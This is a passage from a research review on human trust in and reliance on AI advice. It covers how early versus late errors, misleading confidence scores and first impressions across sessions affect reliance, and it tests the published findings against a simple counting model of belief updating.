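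The AI's answers alone brought no significant improvement, but people who also saw accurate explanations made fewer mistakes than any other group. Inaccurate explanations led to more mistakes than no explanations. People who saw inaccurate explanations agreed with the AI less often, so they were rejecting answers that were mostly right. But when the workers later predicted the AI's answers to 20 new questions, the three groups that had seen the AI did equally well, and their estimates of its accuracy did not differ significantly.

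So accurate explanations helped people judge individual answers but taught them little about the model, and in the kitchen-rule experiment they did not even improve the verdicts. The results may differ because of the feedback or because of the task. Each yes-or-no question came with one answer and one explanation, while a verdict on a kitchen rule could require several searches and a count across the week. The earlier study shuffled the videos and questions at random, so it did not test the effect of order. Neither study tested whether explanations with feedback would correct a first impression.

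### What users bring with them

In 2022, Nourani and colleagues added a theory about what happens before the first case. They divide a user's experience into the long-term past, the short-term past and the present. The long-term past includes knowledge of the subject, memories of other AI systems and what the user has heard from other people, for example on social media. Someone opening a new system for the first time has only this to rely on. Each use then leaves impressions that influence the next, and in time these become part of the long-term past that the person brings to other systems.

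In the counting model, the long-term past supplies the imagined successes and failures a user starts with. Background can also affect how people interpret an error. The article cites work by Alison Smith-Renner and colleagues, whose participants expected a machine-learning system to improve with use even when nobody had asked them to correct it. Someone who believes this could dismiss early failures as temporary and be more alarmed by late ones.

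The experiment loosely fits the theory but doesn't test it. The participants were all university students, so their ages and education probably varied little. Before they began, they reported how comfortable they were with machine learning. Comparing the two orders among more and less comfortable students would have been a first check of the theory, but the published analyses don't include this comparison.

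## One large error early or late in a run of advice

The kitchen-video experiment gave its two groups different rules to start with, so the order of the tool's successes varied along with the content of the work. Two research groups avoided this problem by varying whether a bad error came early or late in a run of advice, and they measured what people did with the advice. Both found that an early error reduced reliance more than a late one, but they disagree about whether the loss lasts. The disagreement matters more than the shared finding, because even a user who weighs every case equally would react more strongly to an early error.

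### The two experiments

*When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023) reports two laboratory experiments in which a predictive algorithm made a substantial error, either when people had just started using it or after they had used it for an extended period. The early error reduced reliance substantially and persistently, while the late one reduced it less and only temporarily. When people had more control over how to use the predictions, the timing of the error no longer had a significant effect.

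Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, asked 208 people to judge 14 legal cases, each before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Trust ratings fell significantly after both early and late errors, then soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. The researchers suggest that people build up trust while a system performs well, which makes them more tolerant of later errors.

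The abstracts of both papers report the direction of these effects but not their size or the positions of the errors, so they cannot be used to estimate how much an early error reduces reliance.

Part of the evidence that early errors reduce reliance more than late ones is weaker than it looks, because a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in another do not show that the two falls differ. For example, the weight on advice might drop by 0.10 after an early error and by 0.05 after a late one, each with a standard error of 0.04. Only the early drop is significant (z = 2.5, against 1.25 for the late one), but the difference between them is 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.057, and chance alone often produces a gap that large. Kahr and colleagues mention no direct test of early against late reliance in their abstract. Kim, Yang and Zhang do claim that the impact of an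 error depended on its timing, so their paper is the better evidence that early errors reduce reliance more.

It also matters whether people rely less on the bad advice itself or on later advice. Suppose someone first proposes a sentence of 24 months in a legal case, the algorithm advises 30, and the person settles on 27. The weight on advice is 3/6, or 0.5. If the algorithm absurdly advises 120 months and the person moves to 36, the weight is 12/96, or about 0.13, although the person has moved four times as far. Giving the bad advice little weight is good judgement. The error does harm only if people also discount the sound advice that follows.

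### What a counting user would do

In the counting model, one error lowers the estimate by one divided by the number of cases so far, including imagined ones. Suppose a user starts from one imagined success and one imagined failure. If the only error comes on the third case, the estimate after that case is 60% instead of 80%. If it comes on the twelfth, the estimate is 86% instead of 93%. The early error therefore lowers the estimate by 20 points at first and the late one by 7, but after 14 cases the estimate is 6 points lower in either case.

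The table compares this user with the other two from the 20-case example. Each figure is the gap, in percentage points, between a user who saw one error and a user who saw none.

| How the user weighs cases | Error on case 3: at once | Error on case 3: after case 14 | Error on case 12: at once | Error on case 12: after case 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 20 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Constant learning rate of 0.2 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
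| Weights that shrink by a tenth with each case | 30 | 11 | 4 | 4 |

The constant learning rate fits neither experiment, since it predicts that a late error reduces reliance at least as much as an early one. Some experiments with robots that fail at the end of a task have found that pattern. Counting and shrinking weights both predict that an early error causes a larger immediate drop than a late one. By the end of the run, the timing of the error no longer matters under counting, but under shrinking weights an early error still reduces reliance more.

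In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people worked with an AI that drew diagrams and got 10%, 30% or 50% of them wrong. People who saw more errors used it less. Because the experiment varied the number of errors, it supports the idea that users keep some kind of count, but it cannot show whether they give each error equal weight.

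### From opinions to decisions

Kim, Yang and Zhang report that a late error affects reliance, but that the effect disappears within a few cases. None of the three rules in the table produces this pattern, but the table describes opinions, not reliance. The way opinions translate into reliance can create a sharp difference between early and late errors even when the opinions show no primacy.

Imagine someone who forecasts weekly sales and misses by 10 units on average. An algorithm normally misses by 4 but makes one very bad forecast in 14 weeks. The person learns the true figure each week, works out the algorithm's average miss so far, and uses its next forecast only if that average is below 10. This person is a counting user who also considers the size of errors.

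| Size of the bad miss | Bad miss in week 3 | Bad miss in week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units | Ignores the algorithm for 5 weeks | Never ignores it |
| 80 units | Ignores it for 10 weeks | Ignores it for 1 week |
| 100 units | Ignores it for all 11 remaining weeks | Ignores it for both remaining weeks |

After a miss of 50 units in week 3, the average miss is 19, and it takes five more good forecasts to bring it under 10. The same miss in week 12 raises the average only from 4 to 8. After the late miss, the person thinks less of the algorithm but still does better with it than without it. This closely matches the results of Kahr and colleagues, who found that opinion of the algorithm fell after both errors, while reliance fell only after the early one and later recovered.

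A miss of 80 units causes a long loss of reliance if it comes early and a short dip if it comes late, much as Kim, Yang and Zhang found. So the two papers may disagree only because one used a worse error than the other. Kahr and colleagues call their errors "incidental", while Kim, Yang and Zhang call theirs "substantial", but these words are too vague to show which errors were worse. The task also matters. The same miss would reduce reliance less where people know they are poor forecasters, because they would tolerate more error before giving up on the algorithm.

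The example also explains why trust ratings can change when reliance does not. A rating can move a little after every case, but a person's decision to use the algorithm changes only when their opinion of it crosses a threshold. Someone whose opinion is well above that threshold can lose some trust and still use the algorithm.

### Whether the loss lasts

The sales forecaster ends week 14 with the same average miss no matter which week the bad forecast came in. That final average is 7.3 units when the bad forecast misses by 50 and 9.4 when it misses by 80, so in both of those rows the person is using the algorithm again by the last week. Evidence for primacy therefore requires the early-error group to still rely less on the algorithm at the end, and a long slump that is over by then doesn't count.

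Read literally, the results of Kim, Yang and Zhang pass this test, because the late-error group recovered and the early-error group did not. That would be a real order effect, which no counting user could show. But this holds only if "persistent" means that the loss lasted until the end of the session. If it means only that the early loss lasted for more cases than the late one, the sales forecaster would show the same pattern.

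Kahr and colleagues' participants had recovered by the end, as counting predicts, but not finding a remaining gap is weak evidence that none exists. If the 208 people had split into two equal groups, the 95% interval around the difference between them would extend about 0.27 standard deviations either way. The study could easily have missed a lasting loss of a quarter of a standard deviation, which would matter in practice if it went on for months. Comparing each person with their own earlier behaviour is more sensitive, but it mixes the effect of the error with any general drift, such as people relying on the advice more as they tire.

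The position of an error also changes how much time people have to recover. In a run of 14 cases, an error on the third leaves 11 for recovery and an error on the twelfth leaves two. A comparison on the last case should therefore favour the early-error group, so it is striking if that group still relies on the advice less. After a late error, so few cases remain that it is hard to tell how long the loss of reliance lasts. Researchers need enough further cases to see reliance recover before they can call the loss temporary.

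The definition of recovery also matters. If it means returning to the estimate held just before the error, the counting user with two imagined cases needs three right answers after an error on case 3, but 12 after an error on case 12. The early error lowers the estimate more, but the estimate was lower to begin with and moves quickly while there is little evidence. Kahr and colleagues conclude that trust recovers more quickly after late errors, the reverse of what counting predicts. This suggests that people who have settled on a good opinion of a system treat a single failure as a fluke. It could also mean that their trust had barely fallen, leaving little to recover.

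Mesters, in *When the AI is wrong*, placed an early or a late error in the advice of a simulated AI assistant at a simulated chemical plant, and predicted from earlier research that the early error would lower perceived trustworthiness more. Even a user who only tracked how often the AI had been right would show this difference straight after the error, because fewer correct answers come before an early error. Confirming the prediction would therefore be weak evidence of primacy unless the difference lasted to the end. Giving both groups the same ten or 20 cases with correct advice afterwards would show how long each loss of trust lasts, especially if a third group never saw an error.

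### Earlier good cases as a cushion

Kahr and colleagues interpret their results to mean that a run of good advice protects a system from the effects of a later error. This protection is partly just a matter of counting cases, so its strength depends on what people expected beforehand as well as on what they have seen. Someone who starts as if they had already seen nine cases would lose 8 points after an error on case 3 and 5 points after an error on case 12, so the timing of the error hardly matters for them. Someone who starts as if they had seen two cases would lose 20 and 7 points.

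Biswas and colleagues' method for measuring the number of imagined cases would therefore be useful, because without it nobody can tell whether a given early loss of reliance is excessive. A drop of 8 points would be about right for one person and far too small for another.

Expectations probably also affect reliance case by case. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* used computational modelling to explain when people agreed with an AI's advice in a deepfake-detection task. Their willingness to agree depended on their trust in the AI, which changed during the task and was based on how capable they expected the AI to be.

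An experiment could test whether late errors do less damage because users have seen more evidence by then. Before the first case, researchers would credibly tell some participants that the algorithm was right on 85 of its last 100 cases. A counting user who accepts this record would lower their estimate of the algorithm's accuracy by about one percentage point after an error anywhere in the run, so the timing effect should almost vanish. If early errors still do more damage, something other than scarce evidence is contributing. People may give special weight to what they see for themselves at the start, or they may not believe the record.

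Both experiments found smaller losses after late errors, which suggests that most participants thought of the algorithm as fixed and the error as an accident. A single error gives them little reason to think otherwise, though three in a row at the end would give them more. A long good run could still make an error worse, because someone who has seen 11 perfect forecasts may take a wild twelfth as a sign that the algorithm has broken and stop using it. That inference is sound for a system that can change.

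A long record of success is not always good for the user. An AI might be right 100 times in a row and then, after an update, only half the time. A user who estimates its accuracy by counting successes and failures, starting from one imagined case of each, would need about 150 further cases before the estimate fell below 70%. If the AI had been right only ten times before the update, the user would need 14. If users never discount old cases, those with more experience of a system should therefore take longer to notice that it has got worse.

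Kahr raises the same worry in her doctoral dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (Eindhoven University of Technology, December 2025). It combines the legal experiment with three other experiments, one lasting two weeks, and interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Kahr concludes that some initial experiences can anchor people's behaviour and lead to temporary over-reliance or under-reliance. Familiarity made people more tolerant of errors, which she says may not always be appropriate. The University of Zurich's *Patricia Kahr receives her Doctorate!* more bluntly calls the danger "uncritical compliance". The word "temporary" fits the recovery in her legal experiment better than the persistent loss that Kim, Yang and Zhang describe. The dissertation does not resolve this conflict, because it draws on the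 same 14-case experiment.

### Why control might remove the effect

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithms did better than people. Their *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, published in a journal in 2018, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Kim, Yang and Zhang's result extends this to the timing of errors. People with more control did not rely on the algorithm significantly more or less after an early error than after a late one.

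Control could have this effect because it limits the damage. The sales forecaster above had to decide whether to use each forecast before seeing it, so the only protection against another disaster was to stop using the algorithm. If the forecaster could see each forecast first and replace an absurd one with their own, the miss in the bad week would be 10 units, whatever the algorithm predicted. The average miss would then be 6 units after an error in week 3 and 4.5 after one in week 12. Both are well under 10, so the forecaster would keep using the algorithm either way, and the timing effect would disappear without any change in how they weigh evidence.

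This works only for errors that people can recognise before they act. In a shop that usually sells 200 units, a forecast of 900 is easy to spot as an error, but one that is off by 30 may not be. In the insect experiment, novices seem to have accepted wrong labels because nothing about them looked wrong. Control should therefore help most with the large, obvious errors that do the most harm to a system's reputation.

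Control may also turn an all-or-nothing decision into a gradual one. The counting user's estimate of the algorithm's accuracy falls from 75% to 60% after an error on case 3, or from 92% to 86% after one on case 12. If this user would be right 70% of the time alone and has to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement, the early error makes them switch and the late one does not. If they can instead blend the two, weighting each in proportion to its estimated accuracy, the algorithm's weight drops from 0.52 to 0.46 after the early error and from 0.57 to 0.55 after the late one. The timing effect shrinks to a difference of about 0.04 between the two drops, which is too small for most laboratory experiments to detect.

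Both of these explanations depend on people using control to correct or dilute a bad forecast. Control seems to help in another way too, because Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that even slight control over forecasts made people willing to use an algorithm. Someone who can change each forecast by at most two units can do almost nothing about a miss of 80, which suggests that people felt involved or felt that they shared responsibility for the result. In Kim's research on error timing, summarised on Indiana University's web page *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, users who could adjust their dependence on the AI said they were more satisfied and more willing to rely on it. These are self-reports, though, and people who enjoy using a tool do not necessarily use it well.

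An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by letting one group overrule the algorithm freely and another make only a token adjustment, with the same large error placed early or late. The timing effect should vanish only in the group with full freedom if people need to be able to limit the damage, and in both groups if feeling involved is enough.

Control can also make forecasts less accurate, which a measure of reliance alone would not show. If the sales forecaster moves every forecast halfway to their own, and both tend to miss in the same direction, the average miss in ordinary weeks rises from 4 units to 7. That is still better than the forecaster's average miss of 10 units when working alone, but worse than replacing only the absurd forecast and leaving the ordinary ones untouched.

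## Betting on confidence scores after the AI has been confidently wrong

The experiments on a single large error varied when an algorithm gave bad advice, but an AI's confidence scores can also mislead people. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, using a betting game in which the scores were informative at first, became misleading for a few cases and then went back to normal. People bet less after the misleading cases, and their bets had hardly recovered 45 cases later.

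### How the game worked

The researchers recruited 297 people online and told them they would evaluate a question-answering system. Each person worked through 60 cases, which took under seven minutes on average. In each case, they saw a question, the AI's answer and its confidence score, judged whether the answer was right or wrong, and bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement. They then learned whether they were right and won or lost the amount they bet.

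The researchers used ChatGPT to write trivia and maths problems that seem answerable but lack a key piece of information. They had tried real trivia first, but some participants looked up the answers to win more money. With invented questions, the AI's confidence score was the only useful clue. The researchers also simulated the AI, which produced three kinds of case.

| Kind of case | How often the AI was right | Score when right | Score when wrong |
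|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 45–85% | 20–55% |
| Confidently wrong | Never | – | 70–100% |
| Unconfidently right | Always | 10–40% | – |

The researchers call the ordinary cases calibrated, but the scores don't match accuracy as that word normally implies. Every ordinary answer marked above 55% was right and every one marked below 45% was wrong. With scores assigned this way, the average gap between score and accuracy is about 27 percentage points. The published figure is 0.29%, which looks like the proportion 0.29 with a percent sign added. The scores were still very useful, since judging every answer marked 45% or more as right and the rest as wrong would have been correct in about 91% of ordinary cases. The control group, which saw only ordinary cases, judged 92% correctly by one of the paper's counts and 89% by another, so it did about as well as anyone could.

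Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the size of the bet as a measure of trust, but people bet on their own judgement, so it measures how well they thought they could read the scores. Someone who was sure that an answer was wrong could bet 10 cents against the AI. People stood to win or lose the same amount, so anyone who cared only about money should have bet the full 10 cents whenever they were more than 50% sure. The control group bet about 7 cents on average, which suggests that people used the bet to express how sure they were, or disliked losing.

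### Confidently wrong and unconfidently right answers

In the main comparison, two groups saw 10 ordinary cases, then five in which the AI's confidence was misleading, then 45 more ordinary ones. In those five cases, the AI was confident but wrong for one group and unconfident but right for the other.

The confidently wrong answers clearly lowered both people's bets and their accuracy. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89%. To guard against chance differences between the groups, the researchers also compared each person's bets before and after the block and found a drop of 1.4 cents.

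The five correct answers given with low confidence also lowered bets, but by much less. A user who counted only right and wrong answers would have thought better of the AI after them, so people were evidently keeping track of what the confidence scores meant.

The two kinds of error differed less in their effect on earnings than in their effect on bets. After the block, the control group earned 5.2 cents per case, the group that had seen right answers given with low confidence earned 4.2, and the group that had seen wrong answers given with high confidence earned 4.0. The researchers compared each of these two groups with the control group but report no direct test between them, so the claim that confident errors do more harm is better supported for bets than for earnings.

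Part of the difference in bets may also come from how the study generated its cases. The confidently wrong answers had confidence scores of 70% or higher, and about 26% of ordinary cases were right answers with scores between 70% and 85%. The unconfidently right answers had scores between 20% and 40%, a range that included only about 17% of ordinary cases. So even a careful user had reason to be wary of more cases after the confident errors.

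Two further groups, of 31 people each, saw a mixture of trivia and maths questions, and the AI was confidently wrong on only one of the two types. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. People seem to have judged the AI partly separately on each type. They also seem to have taken errors on one type as evidence about the whole system, which is sensible if the same system produces both sets of scores.

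### How slowly the bets recovered

The researchers also varied the number of confidently wrong answers. The table shows average bets and earnings in cents.

| Confidently wrong answers | People | Bet, up to case 40 | Bet, cases 41–60 | Judged correctly, cases 41–60 | Earned per case after the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% | 5.3 |
| 1 | 27 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 88% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 39 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 82% | 5.0 |
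| 5 | 30 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 90% | 4.0 |
| 7 | 30 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 86% | 3.7 |
| 9 | 30 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 84% | 2.9 |

One confident error had no significant effect on bets (p = 0.24), while three or more did. Errors beyond the fifth did not lower bets further, but earnings kept falling. This may be because people were betting on their own judgement. Someone who has seen nine wrong answers in a row with high confidence scores may conclude that a high score means a wrong answer, and bet on that fairly confidently even after it stops being true.

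The researchers varied the block's length and kind but always started it at the eleventh case, so the experiment shows slow recovery but cannot show primacy. The same five errors at cases 46 to 50 might have done as much harm or more. Ten good cases also came before the block, so it was not people's first impression of the AI.

Two of the paper's analyses are poor guides to the speed of recovery. The before-and-after comparison fits each person's bets with a steady trend and a single drop after case 15. The equation doesn't allow the drop to shrink, so the 1.4 cents is a kind of average over the remaining 45 cases. The researchers also take a rise in correct judgements after case 40 as a sign that people adapted. In the group with nine errors, for instance, the share of correct judgements was 72% up to case 40 and 84% afterwards. But the earlier figure may include the confident errors. A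 person who judged 92% of ordinary answers correctly and all nine confident errors wrongly would score 71% over the first 40 cases without having lost any skill.

The bets are better evidence, and they barely changed. The group that saw five errors bet 1.2 cents less than the control group up to case 40 and 1.5 cents less after it. The gap did not shrink in any of the five groups.

### How fast a counting user would recover

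A lasting loss of confidence can be a reasonable response to the AI's errors. Suppose a user believes that answers marked 90% are right nine times out of ten, and holds that belief as strongly as if they had seen ten such answers, nine of them right. The AI then gives ten answers marked 90%, and only three are right. Together that makes 12 right answers out of 20, so the user should now expect answers marked 90% to be right 60% of the time.

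If the scores then become accurate again, 40 further cases add 36 right answers and bring the estimate to 48 out of 60, or 80%. After 100 further cases, it is 102 out of 120, or 85%. The bad block contained seven errors, six more than expected from an accurate score, and those six become a smaller share of the total as cases accumulate but are never removed. The estimate is always 90% minus six divided by the number of cases counted, so getting back to 89% would take 580 further cases. Only answers marked 90% count, so if one answer in five carries that score, 40 further cases require 200 answers from the AI.

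The speed of the early recovery depends on how firmly the user held the original belief.

| Weight of the original belief | After the ten bad cases | After 40 more | After 100 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cases | 40% | 78% | 85% |
| 10 cases | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| 50 cases | 80% | 84% | 86% |

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses a weight of ten as the default for participants whose own answers gave no usable estimate, so the number is more a convention than a measurement. By the hundredth case, the choice of weight makes little difference.

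The order of the cases doesn't change the final estimate either. If the 100 accurate cases come first and the ten bad ones last, the user stays at 90% through the accurate cases, then drops 5 points and again finishes at 102 out of 120, or 85%. When the bad cases come first, the user drops 30 points, then climbs to the same 85% over the 100 accurate cases. A researcher who watched only that user would see trust fall quickly and recover slowly, and might wrongly suspect a bias.

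A user could reasonably recover faster than this by deciding that the bad block was a temporary fault, ignoring it, and returning to 90% at once. In the betting game, five confident errors in a row followed by a long run of good scores might well look like a fault that somebody had fixed.

### Did people in the game recover more slowly than that?

The counting benchmark can be applied roughly to the game itself. A user who follows it counts how often the score pointed the right way, meaning high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, starting from one imagined success and one imagined failure. In ordinary cases the score points the right way about 91% of the time. Just after five confident errors, this user's estimate is 27 points below that of someone in the control group. The gap shrinks to 11 points by case 40 and 7 points by case 60, so a counting user would also show some distrust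 at the end of the session.

But the counting user's gap was only about half as large over the last 20 cases as over the 25 before them, while the participants' gap in bets did not shrink that much. The bets up to case 40 may include the ten cases before the block, when the groups had no reason to differ. If so, the gap just after the block was wider than the table suggests, but even after correcting for that, it shrank by a quarter at most. All five groups were compared with the same control group of 39 people, so an unusual control group could have produced this pattern. If it didn't, people recovered more slowly than counting would predict.

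This need not mean that they gave the bad block too much weight. Biswas and colleagues found another possible reason when they reanalyzed their earlier data from 240 people, who had reported after every case how accurate they expected the AI to be. In that data, 67.3% of the reports did not change at all, and people were more likely to change their report when the outcome surprised them. When they did change it, they moved it almost as far as they should have under the counting model. The first analysis had found an average change of half the proper amount because it combined these larger changes with the many reports that did not change.

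In the betting game, this would make trust fall more easily than it rises. Each confident error is a large surprise that gives people a reason to lower their bet. Trust recovers through many expected successes, each of which should raise the estimate by very little. In the 90% example, the first right answer after the bad block raises it by 1.9 points, and a right answer 40 cases later raises it by about 0.3. A person who finds each change too small to alter their last bet may never add the changes up. Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged report may hide a small change of mind or come from rounding or fatigue, and the same is true of an unchanged bet.

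On this account, a block of errors would leave people stuck at a lower bet whether it came early or late, so the account explains slow recovery without a primacy effect.

### Predicting the next bet

Dhuliawala and colleagues also trained statistical models to predict, in each case, whether the person would judge the AI's answer to be right and how much they would bet. They tested the models on people left out of the training data, apparently only 18 of them.

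| Model | Correct predictions of the judgement | Average miss on the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction every time | 69.2% | 3.2 cents |
| Decision trees, using only the current score | 81.8% | 2.9 cents |
| Linear models, using the score and averages of past behaviour | 82.0% | 2.1 cents |
| Decision trees, using the same information | 82.8% | 2.0 cents |
| Simple neural network, using the same information | 82.9% | 1.9 cents |
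| Recurrent neural network, reading the cases in order | 85.0% | 1.8 cents |

A person's history with the AI helps a good deal in predicting their bets. The researchers conclude that trust is complex enough to call for non-linear models, and that models which capture past interactions well, such as recurrent networks, predict it better. The recurrent network's internal state did shift most sharply around the confidently wrong answers. But it predicted bets only 0.1 cents more accurately than a network that knew only averages of the past, which is weak evidence that the order of past interactions matters. Past behaviour also reflects the person as much as the AI. The most useful predictor was the person's average bet so far, and someone who bet 9 cents in the first ten cases may simply prefer to bet that much.

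### Whether people notice misleading scores

People easily notice five confident errors in a row when they see the truth after every case, but real scores are usually wrong in less obvious ways. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice when an AI's confidence scores are consistently ten points too high or too low. Participants identified the city in a photograph as New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's confidence scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten photographs without feedback, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident.

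Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one answered correctly, which is worse than guessing among three options. Most people thought the scores were fine. This is hardly their fault, because without feedback they could compare the AI only with their own guesses, which were right about 65% of the time. Even with feedback, ten cases would have been too few. An AI that was right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer out of ten about a third of the time, so seven out of ten is little evidence of overconfidence. A user would need well over 100 cases to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point bias.

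The scores still influenced people. By the researchers' measures, over-reliance was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the calibrated one. Under-reliance was 83% with the underconfident AI and 73% with the calibrated one. Advice from the calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 12 points, compared with about 7 points for advice from either of the others.

In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback on the first ten photographs. About three-quarters of those with a biased AI now described it correctly, but because they had been told the answer, this is weak evidence of whether people can discover a bias for themselves. People who knew that the AI was overconfident followed its wrong answers less, but they also rejected more of its right ones, and their accuracy improved no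 more than before. Their trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although it was right exactly as often as the AI in the first experiment. As in the betting game, doubts about the confidence scores spread to something people had less reason to doubt, in this case the AI's predictions.

People can learn to correct for biased confidence scores if they get feedback and the bias is large enough. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI's answers were right, over 50 cases with immediate feedback. The AI was right half the time. Its scores were accurate for one group, too high for another, too low for a third and reversed for a fourth, so that low scores went with right answers. From the first ten cases to the last ten, correct judgements rose from 55% to 87% in the group whose scores were too high, and from 62% to 88% in the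 group whose scores were too low. Reversed scores were much harder to learn, with correct judgements rising from 42% to 69% and 44% of the group never learning the pattern.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula for how a person reads a score:

log-odds of the AI being right = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of the score

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). After each case, the person adjusts both baseline trust and sensitivity by a fixed fraction of the error in their last expectation. In the group whose scores were too high, the fitted values imply that people at first took a score of 60% to mean the AI had about a 70% chance of being right, and by the end about a one in three chance. Baseline trust changed faster after wrong answers in this group, and faster after right answers in the group whose scores were too low. People seem to have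 learned most from whichever outcome showed that the scores were biased.

Because its learning rates are constant, this model gives recent cases more weight. Someone who learned this way should forget a short bad block fairly quickly, but the participants in the betting game did not. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Li and Steyvers kept each group's scores equally accurate or misleading throughout. Their participants never had to unlearn anything, and a model whose learning slowed over time might fit their data just as well.

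No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to cleanly vary the point in a series of tasks at which confidence scores can be trusted. In *Adjust for Trust*, people worked with a calibrated or an overconfident AI on one of ten randomly drawn sequences of 30 problems. The errors must have fallen at different points in these sequences, but the problems differed as well. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with a mixture of accurate and misleading confidence labels. Accuracy rose by 20 points where the labels were accurate and by 2 points where they were misleading. Everyone saw the puzzles in the same order, and the researchers kept wrong answers and misleading labels out of the first three to prevent excessive distrust. The study therefore could not measure the effect of a bad start.

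Researchers could adapt the betting game to measure primacy by giving one group the confident errors at cases 11 to 15 and another at cases 46 to 50. A user who simply counted right and wrong answers would lose 27 points of confidence in the scores after the early block and 9 after the late one, but would reach the same estimate, about 83%, by case 60. If the early group still bet less at that point and over a further run of identical cases, that would be evidence of primacy.

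## First impressions across several sessions and several tasks

The betting game, like the insect and kitchen-video experiments, took one short sitting. A bad start matters much more if people still hold it against a system days later, or when they turn to a different kind of work. Two research teams tested whether they do, one with a house-search tool used over several days and the other with an assistant that did three jobs. Both teams stress that earlier experience has a lasting effect, but their data show a small effect on what people expect in the next task and hardly any on what they do by a third session.

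### Three sessions of house-hunting

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, had people look for housing on a mock website. Each task described a tenant, such as a student who wanted a shared room for up to €300 and had to be able to register with the municipality. Only one of the 12 houses listed met every requirement, and finding it earned a bonus of £0.25. Participants could click through the houses themselves or press a button to ask the system, which showed one house that it presented as the match. They could submit that house immediately or check its details first.

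Participants did two tasks in each of three sessions held two days apart. The system's advice was either right in both tasks of a session or wrong in both. This gave eight possible schedules, with 24 to 26 people in each. The analysis included 201 of the 255 people who started. After each session, participants filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire, scored from 1 to 7.

The paper shows the trust scores for each session only in a chart, but it reports which differences were significant. Trust fell in all four groups in which a wrong session followed a right one. In the group with one wrong session and then two right ones, trust rose after the second session and again after the third, although the researchers had predicted that people would not regain trust after a bad first session.

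### Do the ratings show that first impressions last?

Tolmeijer and colleagues call first impressions "highly influential", based mainly on the average of each person's three trust ratings. Among the groups with one right session, that average was higher when the right session came first than when it came last (p = 0.013). People with one right session at the start also gave about the same average rating as people with two right sessions at the end.

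This is the same averaging problem as in the insect experiment. The table shows the estimates of a user who starts with one imagined success and one imagined failure and counts two cases per session.

| Advice in sessions 1, 2 and 3 | After session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, wrong | 75% | 50% | 38% | 54% |
| Wrong, right, wrong | 25% | 50% | 38% | 38% |
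| Wrong, wrong, right | 25% | 17% | 38% | 26% |
| Right, right, wrong | 75% | 83% | 63% | 74% |
| Right, wrong, right | 75% | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| Wrong, right, right | 25% | 50% | 63% | 46% |

The counting user's average is 28 points higher when the only right session comes first than when it comes last. It is also slightly higher after one right session at the start (54%) than after two at the end (46%). Equal weighting therefore predicts both findings that the researchers cite as evidence of first impressions, as well as the steady rise in trust after a bad first session.

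Counting also predicts a 28-point gap between the group with two right sessions at the start and the group with two at the end. The researchers found no significant difference between any two of the three groups with two right sessions (the smallest p-value was 0.114). So order affected the ratings no more than counting predicts, and perhaps less. The groups were small, though. The researchers left out the ratings of 26 people who never asked the system for help, and their test statistics imply that they analysed 154 people, or about 19 per group.

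### What people did in the last session

A fairer test compares groups that got the same kind of advice in session 3 but had their first two sessions in opposite orders. Two groups got correct advice in session 1 and wrong advice in session 2, and two got the reverse. In session 3, one group from each pair got correct advice and the other got wrong advice. The table combines the published shares for the two tasks in session 3.

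| Sessions 1 and 2 | Advice in session 3 | Asked the system | Submitted its house after asking | Submitted its house, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | Right | 71% | 86% | 62% |
| Right, wrong | Right | 58% | 82% | 48% |
| Wrong, right | Right | 67% | 63% | 42% |
| Wrong, wrong | Right | 63% | 70% | 44% |
| Right, right | Wrong | 74% | 11% | 8% |
| Right, wrong | Wrong | 56% | 14% | 8% |
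| Wrong, right | Wrong | 63% | 6% | 4% |
| Wrong, wrong | Wrong | 31% | 13% | 4% |

People whose first session had gone badly asked for help slightly more often in the third session than people whose first session had gone well, but submitted the system's house slightly less often once they had seen it. Over all tasks, they submitted it 42% of the time when the advice was right, against 48% for the other group, and 4% against 8% when it was wrong. The experiment gives no good evidence that the first session had a special influence on behaviour four days later, though with about 25 people in a group it could easily have missed a true gap of 15 or 20 points.

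The researchers also rank the groups by how often they asked for help over the whole experiment, and take the ranking as a sign that first impressions matter. But on the first task, before anyone had seen any advice, 85% of one group asked for help, compared with only 54% in two others. Those differences can only be chance, and they affect the averages used for the ranking.

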